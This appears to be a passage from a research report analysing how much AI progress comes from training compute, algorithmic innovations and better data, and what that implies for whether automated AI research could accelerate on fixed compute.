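Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allow for the differences between developers that the standard estimate ignores. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They fitted this equation:

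ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, corrected for guessing. Ten times the compute raises it by 0.789, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%. The period term captures software improvements that spread across the field. The developer term captures each company's lasting advantage, or "secret sauce", which might include better data, private methods or stronger models to learn from. The remainder is what is specific to one model.

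Software efficiency varied greatly. Small developers would have needed about 60 times as much compute as Microsoft to get the same performance, but only 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile for efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. An estimate that assigns every laboratory the same software in a given year leaves out this variation.

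Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model in their first period with the best in their last. They also compared the first model to exceed 15% on the benchmark with the smallest later model from a major developer to do so.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
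| Software shared across the field | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (contributions are rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, increased training compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6% and used roughly 5,000 times the training compute of Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%. Among small models, software explains the progress. Minitron 4B scored slightly higher than Flan UL2 with about a fiftieth of the compute. Shared and private software improvements contributed about equally. If the comparison includes small developers, the reduction in compute reaches almost 8,000-fold.

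Both findings can be true, because they describe different uses of better software. A company trying to build the best possible model combines its software improvements with as much compute as it can afford. One trying to build a cheap model instead uses them to reach a fixed level of capability with less compute, so the second finding is another measure of catching up.

The 5,000-fold increase, however, makes the frontier result look more decisive than it is. The midpoints of the two periods are only about 1.6 years apart, and at 4.5-fold a year, training compute would have grown about 11-fold in that time. Llama 2 70B was the best model in the sample for its period, but OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4. The comparison therefore includes a jump from a fairly small open model to one of the largest models anyone had trained.

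If compute grows at the usual rate, the same equation gives compute and shared software more equal contributions. An 11-fold increase in compute adds about 0.83 to the log-odds, and shared software adds 0.69. Compute then accounts for about 55% of the two combined, compared with the 80–90% that Mertens and colleagues give for frontier performance. Shared software improved 7.5-fold over 1.6 years, or about 3.5-fold a year, which is close to the standard estimate. Oddly, all of that improvement came between the first and second of the study's three periods.

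The compute figures for closed models are also uncertain. Mertens and colleagues took them from a website that estimates parameters and data. The figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. When they removed all of the website's estimates, compute still explained most of the progress at the frontier.

A more serious limitation is that the study leaves out reasoning models, for lack of data on the compute they use while answering. Including the ten that had been found made frontier progress appear less dependent on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. The sample also ends before GPT-5, with its smaller training run. So the study is good evidence about the period when developers improved models mainly by enlarging pretraining, but much weaker evidence about the period since.

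### Compute's share at different rates of software progress

The table below assumes that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and, as in the first section, divides credit between compute and software in proportion to the logarithms of their growth. The last two columns show how fast the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) should rise if each unit increase in the logarithm of effective compute adds 6.5 points (the slope used earlier) or 5 points. These are this report's own calculations from published figures.

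| Software growth per year | Growth in effective compute | Compute's share | ECI gain at 6.5 points per unit | ECI gain at 5 points per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 9× | 68% | 14 | 11 |
| 3× | 13.5× | 58% | 17 | 13 |
| 6× | 27× | 46% | 21 | 16 |
| 10× | 45× | 40% | 25 | 19 |
| 50× | 225× | 28% | 35 | 27 |

Compute supplied more than half of the growth if software improved less than 4.5-fold a year, and less than half if it improved faster. The standard estimate of software improvement is below 4.5-fold and Anson Ho's is above it, but the ranges of both estimates include it.

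The ECI provides a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently risen 14 or 15 points a year. At 6.5 points per unit of the natural log of effective compute, a 15-point rise means that effective compute grew e^(15/6.5), or about 10-fold, a year. A 10-fold annual gain in software would account for all of that growth, even with no increase in compute. Since compute grew 4.5-fold a year, software could have grown only about 2.2-fold.

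But 6.5 probably overstates the effect of compute, because the models used to estimate it also differ in software. Ho, Denain and colleagues measured this bias on their own scale. Their slope was 0.22 when they pooled all their models and 0.168, about 24% lower, when they compared models only within families. Reducing 6.5 by the same proportion gives about 5 points. A rise of 14 to 15 points then implies that effective compute grew about 16- to 20-fold a year, of which software contributed roughly 3.6- to 4.5-fold. That would put compute's share at 50–54%.

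It remains uncertain which models' compute to count. The 4.5-fold figure is the growth of the largest training runs, but most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which implies growth of at most about 1.55-fold a year. If the best models' compute grew that slowly while the index rose by 14 points a year, then at 5 points per unit, software must have improved at least 10-fold a year, and compute accounted for at most about 16% of the gain.

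That calculation agrees with Anson Ho's estimate, but it probably overstates software's share of progress. The two growth rates cover periods that only partly overlap, and published figures for training compute often omit much of the compute used for post-training, generating synthetic data and training the larger models from which developers distil smaller ones. The calculation counts any gains from this omitted compute as software progress, even when developers achieved them by using more chips.

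## Whether algorithmic gains need scale to appear

Researchers running small experiments have reproduced very little of the 22,000-fold gain in software efficiency estimated for the decade or so before 2023. One explanation is that the most important innovations save a great deal of compute in large training runs but little in small ones. In that case, much of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress happened because developers kept scaling up, and that progress would stop if they couldn't continue.

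This is the inseparable view, and it directly challenges the frozen-compute claim.

### Gains in small models

Gundlach and Fogelson tested individual innovations with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They started with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, swapped in older components, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

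Most of the gains were small. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after it. A newer optimizer gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a better way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain. Changing how the learning rate falls during training made a difference of less than 5%.

The gains were smaller still in combination. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as a 2017-style one, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. When Gundlach and Fogelson also included the switch from LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, multiplying predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

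They explain the shortfall with a car analogy. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Similarly, putting one old component into a modern transformer can hurt performance more than replacing all the components together, so ablations exaggerate what each innovation contributed. The size of the shortfall is uncertain. When they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the modern transformer's advantage over the 2017 version was 2.7-fold, much closer to the prediction.

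The paper estimates from other research that innovations it didn't test contributed less than another tenfold gain, so the total gain in small models is less than 100-fold.

### Why the gap with older networks widens

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer can compare each token directly with all the earlier ones in the passage. To find out whether its advantage changes with scale, Gundlach and Fogelson trained transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They then fitted this formula to the best results at each level of compute:

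loss = 1.9 + a / (training compute)^α

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the 2017 version and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate as compute grows, so the changes made since 2017 give roughly the same gain at any scale. The LSTM improves more slowly, so it falls further behind.

The constant a was 86.2 for the modern transformer and 39.7 for the LSTM. At equal loss, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain is proportional to compute raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore almost doubles the gain.

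The other scale-dependent change was correcting Kaplan's proportions of parameters and data. Gundlach and Fogelson calculated the gain from this by assuming that the Chinchilla formula is correct and that developers had followed Kaplan's advice. The two recommendations give almost the same result at around 10^19 FLOP, near the scale Kaplan studied, and diverge in larger runs. The table applies both sets of formulas at several scales.

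| Compute used with the older method (FLOP) | LSTM loss | Transformer loss | Gain from the transformer | Gain from Chinchilla proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 5.26 | 4.70 | 7× | 2.6× |
| 10^18 | 4.37 | 3.73 | 26× | 1.1× |
| 10^20 | 3.71 | 3.09 | 93× | 1.2× |
| 10^22 | 3.23 | 2.68 | 340× | 3.4× |
| 10^24 | 2.88 | 2.41 | 1,200× | 18× |

Only the first row is within the range of the LSTM and transformer experiments. The last column uses Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, including the rounded β that later researchers corrected. With the corrected constants, the gain from Chinchilla proportions at 10^22 FLOP is about 2.2-fold instead of 3.4-fold.

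The transformer's growing advantage depends partly on the choice of measure. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer lowers the loss by 0.56 at both 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP. Measured in compute, the gain rises from 7-fold to 340-fold because the same reduction in loss takes far more compute at the larger scale. Measured by loss, the effects of scale and algorithm separate quite well in this example, since a million-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 2.03 with either network. The close match is partly due to the choice of endpoints, but it shows that the two effects are not inseparable on every measure of progress.

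### The extrapolation to 2023

Gundlach and Fogelson extended these results to the compute budgets of 2023. In the current version of their paper, total efficiency rises 3,360-fold, which is roughly the product of three factors:

- 352 from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7 from adopting Chinchilla's proportions
- 2.6 from everything else they counted

In this calculation, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88% of the algorithmic gain on a logarithmic scale. Both are scale-dependent, meaning they became more valuable as developers spent more on compute.

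Larger figures from the first version are still widely quoted. In that version, the gain was 6,930-fold by 2023 and 21,400-fold by 2025, with 91% of the 2025 gain coming from scale-dependent changes. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the research, gives the 91% figure in its own summary.

A gain of 3,360-fold is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens or many small innovations might explain the gap, but there may be no gap, because the extrapolation is very sensitive to the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents. If this difference is up to 25% smaller or larger, and the loss at 10^16 FLOP stays as measured, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

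The total also depends on which compute budget represents 2023. The factors of 352 and 3.7 correspond to roughly 10^22 FLOP in the table, but Chinchilla was trained with 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP in 2022. At that budget, the same formulas would give a total gain of roughly 40,000-fold. The share due to the two scale-dependent changes is more stable, and they accounted for most of the gain in every variation Gundlach and Fogelson tried.

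The experiments have other limits. LSTMs have been studied far less than transformers at large scale, and someone might find settings that help them scale better. Gundlach and Fogelson did check some obvious possibilities, finding that a two-layer LSTM did worse than a single-layer one and that removing dropout, an older technique for preventing overfitting, lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They didn't vary the training data or test post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress. Their results are therefore good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but much weaker evidence of how large that advantage is in a frontier model.

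### How the starting point changes the measured rate

If an innovation's value grows with compute, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and Fogelson illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which contain many subnetworks but use only a few for each token. The models share the same design, but each uses more compute than the one before.

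These models become 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, because LSTMs fall further behind as budgets grow. Compared with dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, they stay twice as efficient throughout, so they show no progress by that measure. Both figures describe the same models, and no one has invented anything new during the series.

This matters for any forecast that extends a past rate of algorithmic progress into a takeoff. A forecaster who took the 63% as the pace of discovery and assumed that automated researchers would multiply it would be multiplying gains that came from growth in compute. Gundlach and Fogelson point out that progress measured against an old method could continue indefinitely without improving today's models.

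The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem. When Ho and colleagues used the underlying method to estimate software progress, they assumed that better software adds the same amount of capability at every level of compute. They acknowledge that larger training runs might benefit more. To test this, researchers would need to measure how much software progress had raised capability at several fixed compute budgets, which Ho and colleagues left for future work.

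Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with using one slope for both compute and algorithms. If algorithmic progress helps large training runs more than small ones, doubling software efficiency as measured at the frontier might add fewer than 4.5 points to models trained on a smaller, fixed budget.

### Which innovations needed compute to find

Researchers may be able to discover an innovation at small scale even if it works best at large scale. In a takeoff on fixed hardware, how hard the innovation is to discover matters just as much as the scale at which it works best.

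*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts innovations into compute-dependent ones, which help more at larger scales, and compute-independent ones, which help about equally at all scales. Among the innovations it classes as compute-dependent, it estimates from published results a 20- to 50-fold gain for the transformer, 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts models and 4.8- to 7-fold for sparse attention, in which each token is compared with only some of the earlier ones. Two compute-independent innovations, layer normalization (a way of rescaling numbers inside the model) and rotary embeddings (a way of encoding word order), each gave a gain of about 1.7-fold.

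They then trained versions of GPT-2 at two sizes to check the classification. A gain below 1 means the innovation made training less efficient.

| Innovation | Gain with about 50 million parameters | Gain with about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87× | 1.35× |
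| The last two plus FlashAttention, a faster way of running attention | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sparse and multi-query attention did less harm in the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. But neither produced a gain above 1, so the experiment didn't show that scale turns them into improvements. The figures also appear inconsistent. In the larger model, both methods reached a lower loss than the baseline in the same number of training steps, which should mean a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition.

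The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent innovations fell by almost half in the larger model. The comparison covers only two small model sizes, so this might not be a real trend. But if the decline continued at larger sizes, researchers working with small models would overestimate how much such innovations could improve large ones.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that models could still improve if computing power were frozen, since some innovations help even the smallest models. Josephson (2025), a co-author of the study, puts more weight on the innovations that depend on compute. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, he argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and estimates that compute-dependent innovations supplied "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative gain. Their share is lower on a logarithmic scale. If the training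 gains listed above multiplied together, the compute-dependent ones would account for about 86–89%, close to Gundlach and Fogelson's 88%.

The history of the transformer fits only part of Josephson's argument. Its inventors trained their larger model with 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, according to Sanderson and colleagues. A hundred H100 chips running at 30% of their peak speed could now do that in about 13 minutes. The transformer became far more valuable at scale, but its inventors could see that it was better long before then.

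Josephson reports a related objection from Tom Davidson, who argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Davidson also points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though near-frontier runs have become rarer. Josephson replies that even a minor experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. With that much compute, researchers can tell which innovations improve with scale, so they don't need frontier runs to find them.

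His reply answers the objection but weakens the case that a compute freeze would prevent discovery. A company that added no more chips after today would still have enough for a great many experiments of that size. Gundlach and Fogelson's own work also supports Davidson. Their final runs took three days on eight V100s, a much older chip, and still showed that transformers and LSTMs scale differently. But Gundlach and Fogelson knew in advance which comparison to make, whereas a researcher testing hundreds of unproven ideas might discard one that looked as bad as sparse attention did in the 50-million-parameter model.

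### What happens if compute stops growing

Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple formulas for how capability (C) depends on the quality of the algorithms (A) and training compute (T).

The usual assumption is C = A × T, the same product that defines effective compute. If it holds, automated researchers could keep raising capability on fixed hardware as long as they kept finding better algorithms.

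The alternative is C = min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms help only while A is below T. Beyond that point, the developer lacks the compute to benefit from further improvements. The table gives an example in arbitrary units.

| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
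| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2,000,000 | 40,000 |

With compute fixed at 100, the second formula gives the same results as the first until A reaches 100. Capability then stays at 10,000, the square of the available compute, however good the algorithms become. When compute doubles in the last row, capability quadruples because the developer can use more of what researchers have already discovered.

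The last two rows also show how a forecaster could mistake the effect of scaling for an improvement in algorithms. A forecaster who believed the first formula would calculate A by dividing capability by compute. This gives 100 before compute doubles and 200 afterwards, so algorithms seem twice as good even though only compute has changed.

Cunningham and colleagues present the second formula as an extreme case. The measured pattern is milder, since some innovations help at every scale and the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows much more slowly than compute. Cunningham and colleagues also write that Gundlach and Fogelson "show conclusively" that the first formula is wrong. That seems too strong for an extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, though the result is evidence against the formula.

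The short-run claim mostly holds even in the extreme version. If training compute grew by 50% in a three-month takeoff, and new innovations depended on scale as strongly as the transformer did, the additional compute would increase their gains by only about 12%. By the usual slope, that is less than one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with the 3.5 points that the frontier has recently gained every three months. Over several years, the effect would be much larger.

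### Redirecting research towards smaller runs

Cunningham and colleagues also give a counterargument. Researchers may have found algorithms that favour large training runs because compute was growing and their employers needed such algorithms. Companies had little reason to look for methods that made ever better use of a fixed compute budget. They would have a strong reason if compute stopped growing, as would an AI assigned to improve itself on fixed hardware.

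On this account, the historical pattern reflects researchers' choices more than any limit on what is possible. Economists call it directed technical change when inventors concentrate on saving whatever is scarce. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid self-improvement on fixed compute may still be feasible, but only if researchers shift their focus in this way.

Some evidence suggests that small-scale research can achieve a lot. The training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. The target stayed fixed, so a growing advantage in larger runs can't explain the gain. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain it either. That rate is much faster than the progress Gundlach and Fogelson found in small models, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 1.5-fold a year.

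The comparison isn't exact, because the 700-fold figure covers later years and may include better data and adjustments for particular chips. Larger models may have produced some of that data, in which case scale contributed indirectly. A company in a takeoff would also need to improve its best model, which is harder than reaching GPT-2's level more efficiently. Redirected research could probably keep efficiency rising after a compute freeze, but no one has shown that it could replace all the gains that used to come from scaling.

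### What scale-dependence would change in a forecast

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that the scale dependence of algorithmic gains could make a software intelligence explosion seem either less or more likely.

The argument that algorithms alone are less likely to drive a fast takeoff starts with the first version of Gundlach and Fogelson's paper. Algorithmic efficiency grew 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute budgets rose, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it would have grown only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain came from one change, the switch to the transformer. If progress on fixed compute was slower than forecasters thought, they should expect slower progress in future too.

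The 88% share could also be too low. Gundlach and Fogelson treat mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. The studies disagree about its size: one estimates 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10^20. Replacing the twofold gain with the 7-fold one would raise the total for 2023 to about 12,000-fold, and scale-dependent innovations would account for about 97% of it on a logarithmic scale.

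It is less clear whether reinforcement learning depends on scale in the same way. A model has to succeed at a task occasionally before there is anything to reinforce, so the method may work badly or not at all on models below a certain size. Several studies have also found that small models stop improving at a much lower level of performance than large ones. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale to some extent, but no one has measured its compute-equivalent gain across different compute budgets.

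A software intelligence explosion could be more likely because each increase in compute may make new algorithms worth finding. Past progress at small compute budgets would then be a poor guide to what researchers could find at large ones. If an explosion began when training runs used 10^32 FLOP, many useful algorithms might be available that don't work at 10^27 FLOP. But this argument gives no reason to expect those algorithms to be numerous or powerful, so it mostly adds uncertainty. It also implies that the amount of compute available when growth stops may matter as much as the fact that growth stops.

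Larger runs could also make good ideas easier to recognise by widening their advantage over existing methods. A new method usually has to beat an older one that researchers have spent years tuning. A small mistake can hide a 1.2-fold advantage, but a 100-fold advantage would survive a poor implementation. Forethought argues that if no one had invented the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would now obviously outperform an LSTM. Researchers would then need less judgement to choose promising ideas.

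Forethought concludes that if most algorithmic gains need growing compute, a limit on the size of training runs would hold back capabilities for longer than earlier estimates implied. One proposed treaty would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year. At that rate, after five years a run at the cap could match one that needs about 240 times as much compute today. If efficiency doubled every 13 months instead, the multiple would be about 25. Forethought also concludes that a government that tried to slow algorithmic research while letting compute grow would have less success, because each larger generation of training runs would make the remaining discoveries more valuable and easier to find.

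## Whether the gains called algorithmic come from data

Gundlach and Fogelson varied the architecture of their models but not the training data, so if the data-first view is right, they left out the main cause of progress.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the gains called algorithmic come from data. He points out that Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages. Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic text (text written by other models), including maths, code and multiple-choice questions much like those in the benchmarks. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared them for one exam since birth.

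Qwen3's datasets were also bigger, so part of its advantage came from more compute. Millidge admits he has no detailed evidence and proposes a test that would train old and new recipes on both old and new data, with the same compute each time.

### Old and new recipes on old and new data

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and his co-author Han ran nearly this test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to the open model OLMo-2's. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered.

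Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of datasets and recipes from different years, with five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy benchmarks that are mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0-fold, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one gave a gain of 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the two gains combined.

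Multiplying the separate gains from the new recipe and the new data gives 44-fold, but Patel and Han found that together they raised efficiency only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. This implies that a developer who already had the 2025 data would have gained only about 25% in efficiency from the 2025 recipe, although the margins of error are wide.

Even 15-fold is much less than the standard estimate of software progress, which at 3-fold a year comes to 729-fold over six years. The experiment shows that data mattered more than recipes among the gains it could measure, but on a logarithmic scale those gains account for only about 41% of the estimated progress.

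The design also left out the two largest algorithmic gains that Gundlach and Fogelson identified. Every recipe was for a transformer, so the results couldn't include the gain from switching from LSTMs. Patel and Han also looked for the best balance of parameters and data for each combination, which removed any gain from the Chinchilla correction.

They warn that their models may be too small to show many of the benefits of better training recipes. A single H100 could complete one of their largest runs in about nine hours. Many recipe changes keep huge training runs stable or stop them running out of memory, which hardly helps a small run. Better data may also matter less in large models, which have enough capacity to learn from both poor and good text. Strict filtering can even hurt large models, because it leaves so little text that they must train on it repeatedly.

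The experiment may also understate the value of data because most of its datasets were selections from the same web pages, and it didn't cover purchased expert work, synthetic data or reinforcement learning. The result also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, a dataset that includes medical papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than OpenWebText on OLMES, but a programming test might have reversed that order.

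Anson Ho also thinks data plausibly supplied most of the gains, but he isn't sure the figures support this. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he notes that some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found extremely fast software progress.

### Why other studies find smaller gains

Gundlach and Fogelson estimate from published research that better data selection gave at most a 3-fold gain, but they leave it out of their total because they consider the figure too uncertain. They also measure progress by loss, which may miss much of the benefit of better data. Training on exam-style questions, for example, can raise a model's exam scores without making it much better at predicting ordinary web text.

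In a larger study, *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) kept the training recipe fixed and changed only the data. They ran 416 experiments on different ways of selecting from 240 trillion tokens of web text. In models with about 7 billion parameters, changing details of the filtering program raised scores on MMLU, an exam-style test, from 35% to 44%.

A model trained on the best dataset from DataComp-LM scored 6.6 percentage points higher on MMLU than MAP-Neo, the previous best model with public training data, and used 40% less compute. That is at least a 1.7-fold reduction in compute. Another model trained on DataComp-LM data scored 5 points higher than Llama 2 7B with a seventh of the compute. The models in both comparisons also differed in their training recipes, so these reductions don't isolate the effect of data as the filtering experiments do.

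The results conflict less than they seem to, because the apparent size of the gain depends heavily on how bad the old data was. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain covers six years, or about 1.5-fold a year, whereas Li and colleagues improved on MAP-Neo, which was a recent model at the time.

### What better data requires

How much data would limit a takeoff depends on what developers need in order to improve it.

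| Source of improvement | Main requirement | How much AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering and choosing a mixture of sources | Compute for test runs | Nearly all of it |
| Synthetic text | Compute to run models | Write it and check some of it |
| Distillation | A stronger model to learn from | Nearly all of it, once that model exists |
| Reinforcement learning in coding and maths | Compute for repeated attempts | Create many tasks and check the answers |
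| Reinforcement learning in other professions | Experts' time | Part of it, such as drafting marking schemes |

Filtering seems especially easy to automate. Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of limited value, while a simple classifier trained on well-chosen examples worked best. When they compared ten selection methods at several scales, results from models with 412 million parameters correlated at 0.84 with results from models trained with about 285 times as much compute. Each small run took 26 hours on one H100. With 1% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, automated researchers could do about 16,000 such runs a day, then confirm the best results at larger scale.

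Synthetic data and distillation can make scaling look like better software. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10^26 FLOP and uses its answers to train a small one with 10^24 FLOP. If the small model matches an older model that took 10^25 FLOP, the published figures, which usually leave out the large model's compute, show a tenfold gain in efficiency. But the company used about ten times as much compute in total as the older model took. Counting all of the large model's compute toward one small model would also be misleading, since the large model can help train many others.

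AI can already create some of the tasks used in reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-smith, in which a model introduces bugs into working programs, for instance by subtly rewriting a function. SWE-smith keeps each bug that makes an existing test fail, and another model can then practise fixing it.

Learning from such tasks takes a lot of compute. Developers may have a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, and a pass-or-fail grade provides at most one bit of information per attempt. For the longest chains of reasoning, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that models gained less than one bit for every 10,000 tokens they generated. More efficient methods would help, but developers who use these tasks to make up for a lack of data can easily run short of compute.

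For work that a program can't easily grade, developers still rely heavily on people. According to Kourabi and Patel, doctors, lawyers and finance professionals design tasks, write model answers and sometimes grade the results. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds tasks for several AI developers, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that a shortage of expert knowledge severely limits task production. For example, his company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are few good ones to hire.

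The data-first view could therefore support or weaken the frozen-compute claim. Epoch AI suggests that better tasks for reinforcement learning might drive an intelligence explosion even if training compute stopped growing. But if every improvement required more human experts, progress wouldn't be self-sustaining.

### The gap in data efficiency between models and people

People need far less data than today's models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person encounters about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, up to a million times as many.

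That comparison is a little unfair, since models learn about far more subjects than any person does. Patel's better evidence concerns skills learned later. AI companies employ hundreds of experts to teach a single skill to a model that has already been trained on much of the internet, whereas an experienced programmer doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language.

Patel doubts that evolution explains the gap, because the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of leading models take up terabytes. He also doubts that people make up the difference through sight and hearing, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else.

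There is also strong evidence that making current models bigger wouldn't close the gap. *The data black hole at the center of AI* uses the Chinchilla formula to calculate that even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed for a given loss only about 10-fold. With the corrected constants used earlier, the reduction for Chinchilla is about 7-fold. A new learning method might follow a different formula, however.

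*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that much of the gap comes from comparing an experienced person with an untrained network. It cites an experiment in which disguising the familiar visual cues in a simple video game raised people's completion time from under 2 minutes to more than 20. In this view, much of what looks like fast learning depends on what people already know, and AI would probably need more compute than leading systems now use to match it.

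In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes says that no known algorithm can explore virtual worlds, videos and books for the equivalent of 18 years and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author partly agrees, but still gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The larger version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current driving computers. If that is right, researchers couldn't close the gap through software alone.

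### Whether missing data would slow a takeoff

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes the strongest case that a lack of data would limit the gains from better algorithms. The internet contains a great deal of actual code, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. Learning from these is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Better data efficiency doesn't help if there is no relevant data to learn from.

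Reed also doubts that AI could generate the missing data itself, because it wouldn't know whether its simulations were realistic. Even in programming, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular benchmark. In business, some information doesn't exist until customers respond to a real product. Reed concludes that AI would have to learn most skills through slow, expensive use in the world.

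Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that automated researchers don't need to learn every job first. They could begin with AI research, where they can observe the work directly, and use it to discover a more efficient way of learning. The same learning algorithm has mastered both chess and Go, even though a model trained on chess can't play Go. Researchers could develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, then test it on very different ones.

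This answers much of Reed's argument as it applies to the takeoff itself. His essay is mainly about how soon AI would surpass people at everything other than AI research. But Transformer reports that he also expects a shortage of data to slow AI research, because skills such as designing experiments and judging which ideas are promising depend on experience that nobody has written down. He thinks this could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

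Forethought accepts that data would slow AI research in two ways. One is that developers now improve data largely by extracting what human experts already know, and once AI surpasses those experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist. This could matter a lot if data has supplied most software progress. If data's share is two-thirds, as in Patel and Han's experiment, and improving data takes twice as long, software growth of 3-fold a year would fall to about 2.1-fold, before any speed-up from automated researchers.

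Forethought calls the other obstacle a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand transformers partly because people have written many explanations of them and many programs that use them. An AI that invented a replacement would have only its own notes to learn from, so it might be worse at research with the new method than with the old one. It could generate many examples, but that would take time and compute.

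Forethought argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each would make every step harder by about the same amount. The table tests this with four equal improvements that would take 8, 4, 2 and 1 months without a data problem. In the other columns, the shortage makes the first improvement take 50% longer.

| Months needed | No data problem | Same delay factor each time | Delay factor grows 1.5-fold each time | Delay factor doubles each time |
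|---|---|---|---|---|
| First improvement | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 6.8 | 12 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 12 |
| Total | 15 | 22.5 | 32.8 | 48 |

With a constant delay factor, the takeoff is slower but accelerates just as sharply. It still accelerates if the factor grows 1.5-fold each time, but not if the factor doubles. So Forethought's conclusion requires only that the delay factor grow more slowly than the improvements would otherwise speed up.

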